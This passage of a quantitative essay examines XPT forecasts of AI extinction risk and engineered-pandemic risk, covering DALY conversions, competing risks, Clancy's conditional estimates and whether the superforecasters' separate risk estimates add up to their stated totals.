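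The pandemic estimate is a health burden and the AI estimate is a probability of extinction, so they can't be compared directly. A rough conversion is possible, though. If 8.2 billion people died and each lost 40 years of healthy life, the loss would be about 330 billion DALYs. The expected loss is then 1.2 billion DALYs at the superforecasters' 0.38% probability and 10 billion at the AI experts' 3%. The Commission's figure for obesity is 23 billion.

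On this scale, the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk from AI equals between two and three COVID-19 pandemics, only just above the Commission's threshold for the lower group. The conversion leaves out future generations and any AI disaster that some people survive, and an expected loss isn't the same as a gap between best and worst cases. Still, the conversion shows that AI tops the list because of the kind of harm it might do, not because its expected loss of healthy years this century is larger.

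### When one risk changes the other

If AI caused human extinction in 2050, there could be no pandemic in 2080, just as a patient who dies of a heart attack at 60 can't die of cancer at 70. Medical statisticians call heart attacks and cancer competing risks, because anything that makes one less likely gives the other more time to happen.

This effect is small as long as the risk of extinction is small. Even if the AI experts' 3% is right, extinction from AI can remove at most about 3% of the pandemic risk, lowering a 4% estimate to roughly 3.9%. An AI catastrophe that most people survived could instead raise the pandemic risk, because hospitals and vaccine factories might stop working.

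AI that transforms medicine could matter much more. If it produced a vaccine within days of every outbreak, the worst pandemics might become nearly impossible. The same AI could also make dangerous pathogens easier to build. The XPT asked for what Williams calls "all-things-considered" estimates, so participants had to include these possibilities in one number. A low forecast for pandemics in 2100 could mean that the forecaster thinks biotechnology is fairly safe, or that she expects AI to change the world before biotechnology becomes very dangerous.

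#### Clancy's estimate for a world without transformation

Clancy tried to separate these two views. His model of the benefits of science assumes that the future broadly resembles the past, so he needed an estimate of the risk of an engineered pandemic in a future where AI has not transformed society and humanity has not died out from some other cause.

He started with extinction. If extinction from engineered pathogens and extinction from other causes are independent, then

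P(other extinction) = 1 − (1 − P(any extinction)) / (1 − P(pathogen extinction))

For the experts, this is 1 − 0.94 / 0.99, or 5.1%. To estimate the chance that AI transforms society, Clancy used the XPT's question on whether the world economy will grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100. He treated extinction and transformation as mutually exclusive and added their probabilities.

The chance of a pandemic, X, can then be split between futures with and without such a break from the past:

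P(X) = P(X if no break) × P(no break) + P(X if break) × P(break)

Clancy assumed that pandemics are impossible after a break, so the last term is zero. Dividing the XPT forecast by the chance of no break gives the forecast he wanted, which is conditional on no break.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from other causes | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| Economic growth above 15% in some year | 2.75% | 25% |
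| Either of these | 3.65% | 30.1% |
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity | 4% | 10.25% |
| The same, if there is no break | 4.16% | 14.62% |

The adjustment hardly changes the superforecasters' forecast, because they thought a break was unlikely, but it raises the experts' forecast by more than 40%. On this reading, the experts appear calm about pandemics late in the century partly because they expect AI to have transformed the world by then.

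However, Clancy's assumption makes the adjustment too large. His formula counts no pandemic risk for a world that AI transforms in 2090, even though that world would already have faced decades of it. If the yearly chances of a pandemic and of a break are both constant, and pandemics become impossible only after the break, the experts' 10.25% rises to about 12%, not 14.62%.

The direction of the adjustment is also uncertain, because rapid economic growth could coincide with better vaccines or with more bioterrorism. Suppose the experts thought a transformed world had a 20% chance of such a pandemic, because AI would put biological weapons within many more people's reach. Their estimate of 10.25% would then imply a chance of only about 6% in a world without transformation.

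The experts' column also combines several groups. The chance of extinction comes from all the experts, the growth forecast from AI specialists and the pandemic forecast from biorisk specialists. Clancy acknowledges this and notes that experts in different fields had strongly correlated views on catastrophic risk, which should reduce the bias. But 14.62% may not be close to what any one person believed.

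#### From conditional forecasts to yearly deaths

Clancy used the conditional forecasts for 2030 and 2050 to estimate when engineered pandemics might become more common. He assumed that the yearly chance jumps once, when the necessary technology arrives, and dated the jump to 2037 or 2038. The superforecasters' answers then imply a rise from 0.04% to 0.08% a year, and the experts' answers imply a rise from 0.18% to more than 0.5%. A later date would make the jump larger, because the yearly chance would have to be higher to reach the same total by 2050.

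Clancy then converted these rates into each person's yearly chance of dying. The added danger is equivalent to an extra pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 was in 2021 every 48 years under the superforecasters' estimates, and every two and a half years under the experts'. He considers the forecasts only weak evidence that the risk will jump at all.

These conditional figures are not comparable with the XPT's ordinary forecasts for AI, because the condition rules out futures in which AI transforms society or wipes out humanity, and those futures contain much of the AI risk. The conditional figures are useful for judging how dangerous biotechnology would be if AI changed little. A government deciding how to divide its money between the two dangers needs estimates of both risks in the future it expects, including the chance that AI transforms society.

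### Whether the separate risks add up

XPT participants estimated the total risk of catastrophe in a separate question, which is a check on their estimates of each risk. The table gives the superforecasters' medians for 2100.

| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% |
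| Asteroids, volcanoes and other non-human causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| All of these, if independent | 7.8% | 0.47% |
| Total that superforecasters stated | 9.05% | 1% |

If the causes are independent, the chance that none leads to a catastrophe is 0.992 × 0.99 × 0.9787 × 0.96 × 0.9995, or 92.2%. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 7.8%, 1.3 percentage points less than the stated total.

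Shared causes can't explain the gap, since counting each epidemic only once would lower the combined figure, to 7.0% if AI were involved in every catastrophe from an engineered pathogen. The assumption of independence can't explain it either, since the risks would add up to only 8% even if no two catastrophes could both happen.

The median estimate of total risk can differ from the sum of the median estimates for each risk, even when each person's total is the sum of their own two estimates, as in this invented example.

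| | AI | Nuclear war | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 6% | 1% | 7% |
| Ben | 1% | 6% | 7% |
| Carla | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 7% |

The medians for the two risks add up to 2%, but the median total is 7%, because Anna and Ben are each very worried about a different danger. With other sets of answers, the median total can be lower than the sum of the medians. In the XPT, people who worried about one risk tended to worry about the others, so the sum of the medians should be closer to the median total than it is here.

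The superforecasters may also have allowed for causes that the table leaves out, such as climate change or a technology nobody has invented yet. For catastrophe, the difference may not need explaining, because 7.8% is well inside the 95% confidence interval that Clancy's report gives for the stated total (6.13% to 10.25%).

The gap for extinction is harder to dismiss, because the named causes add up to less than half of the stated 1%, and the confidence interval for that 1% starts at 0.55%. Some superforecasters may have rounded up to 1% because it seemed suitably small. Others may have expected about half the risk to come from something they hadn't been asked about.

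The missing 0.53 percentage points are about 45 times the superforecasters' median for extinction from all pathogens. If a tenth of that remainder were risk from disease, the ratio of AI to pathogens would fall from 32 to about six. The superforecasters were asked about extinction from disease separately, so they probably didn't have disease in mind as part of the remainder. But the pathogen median is so small that the ratio depends on how they divided a total they seem to have estimated only roughly.
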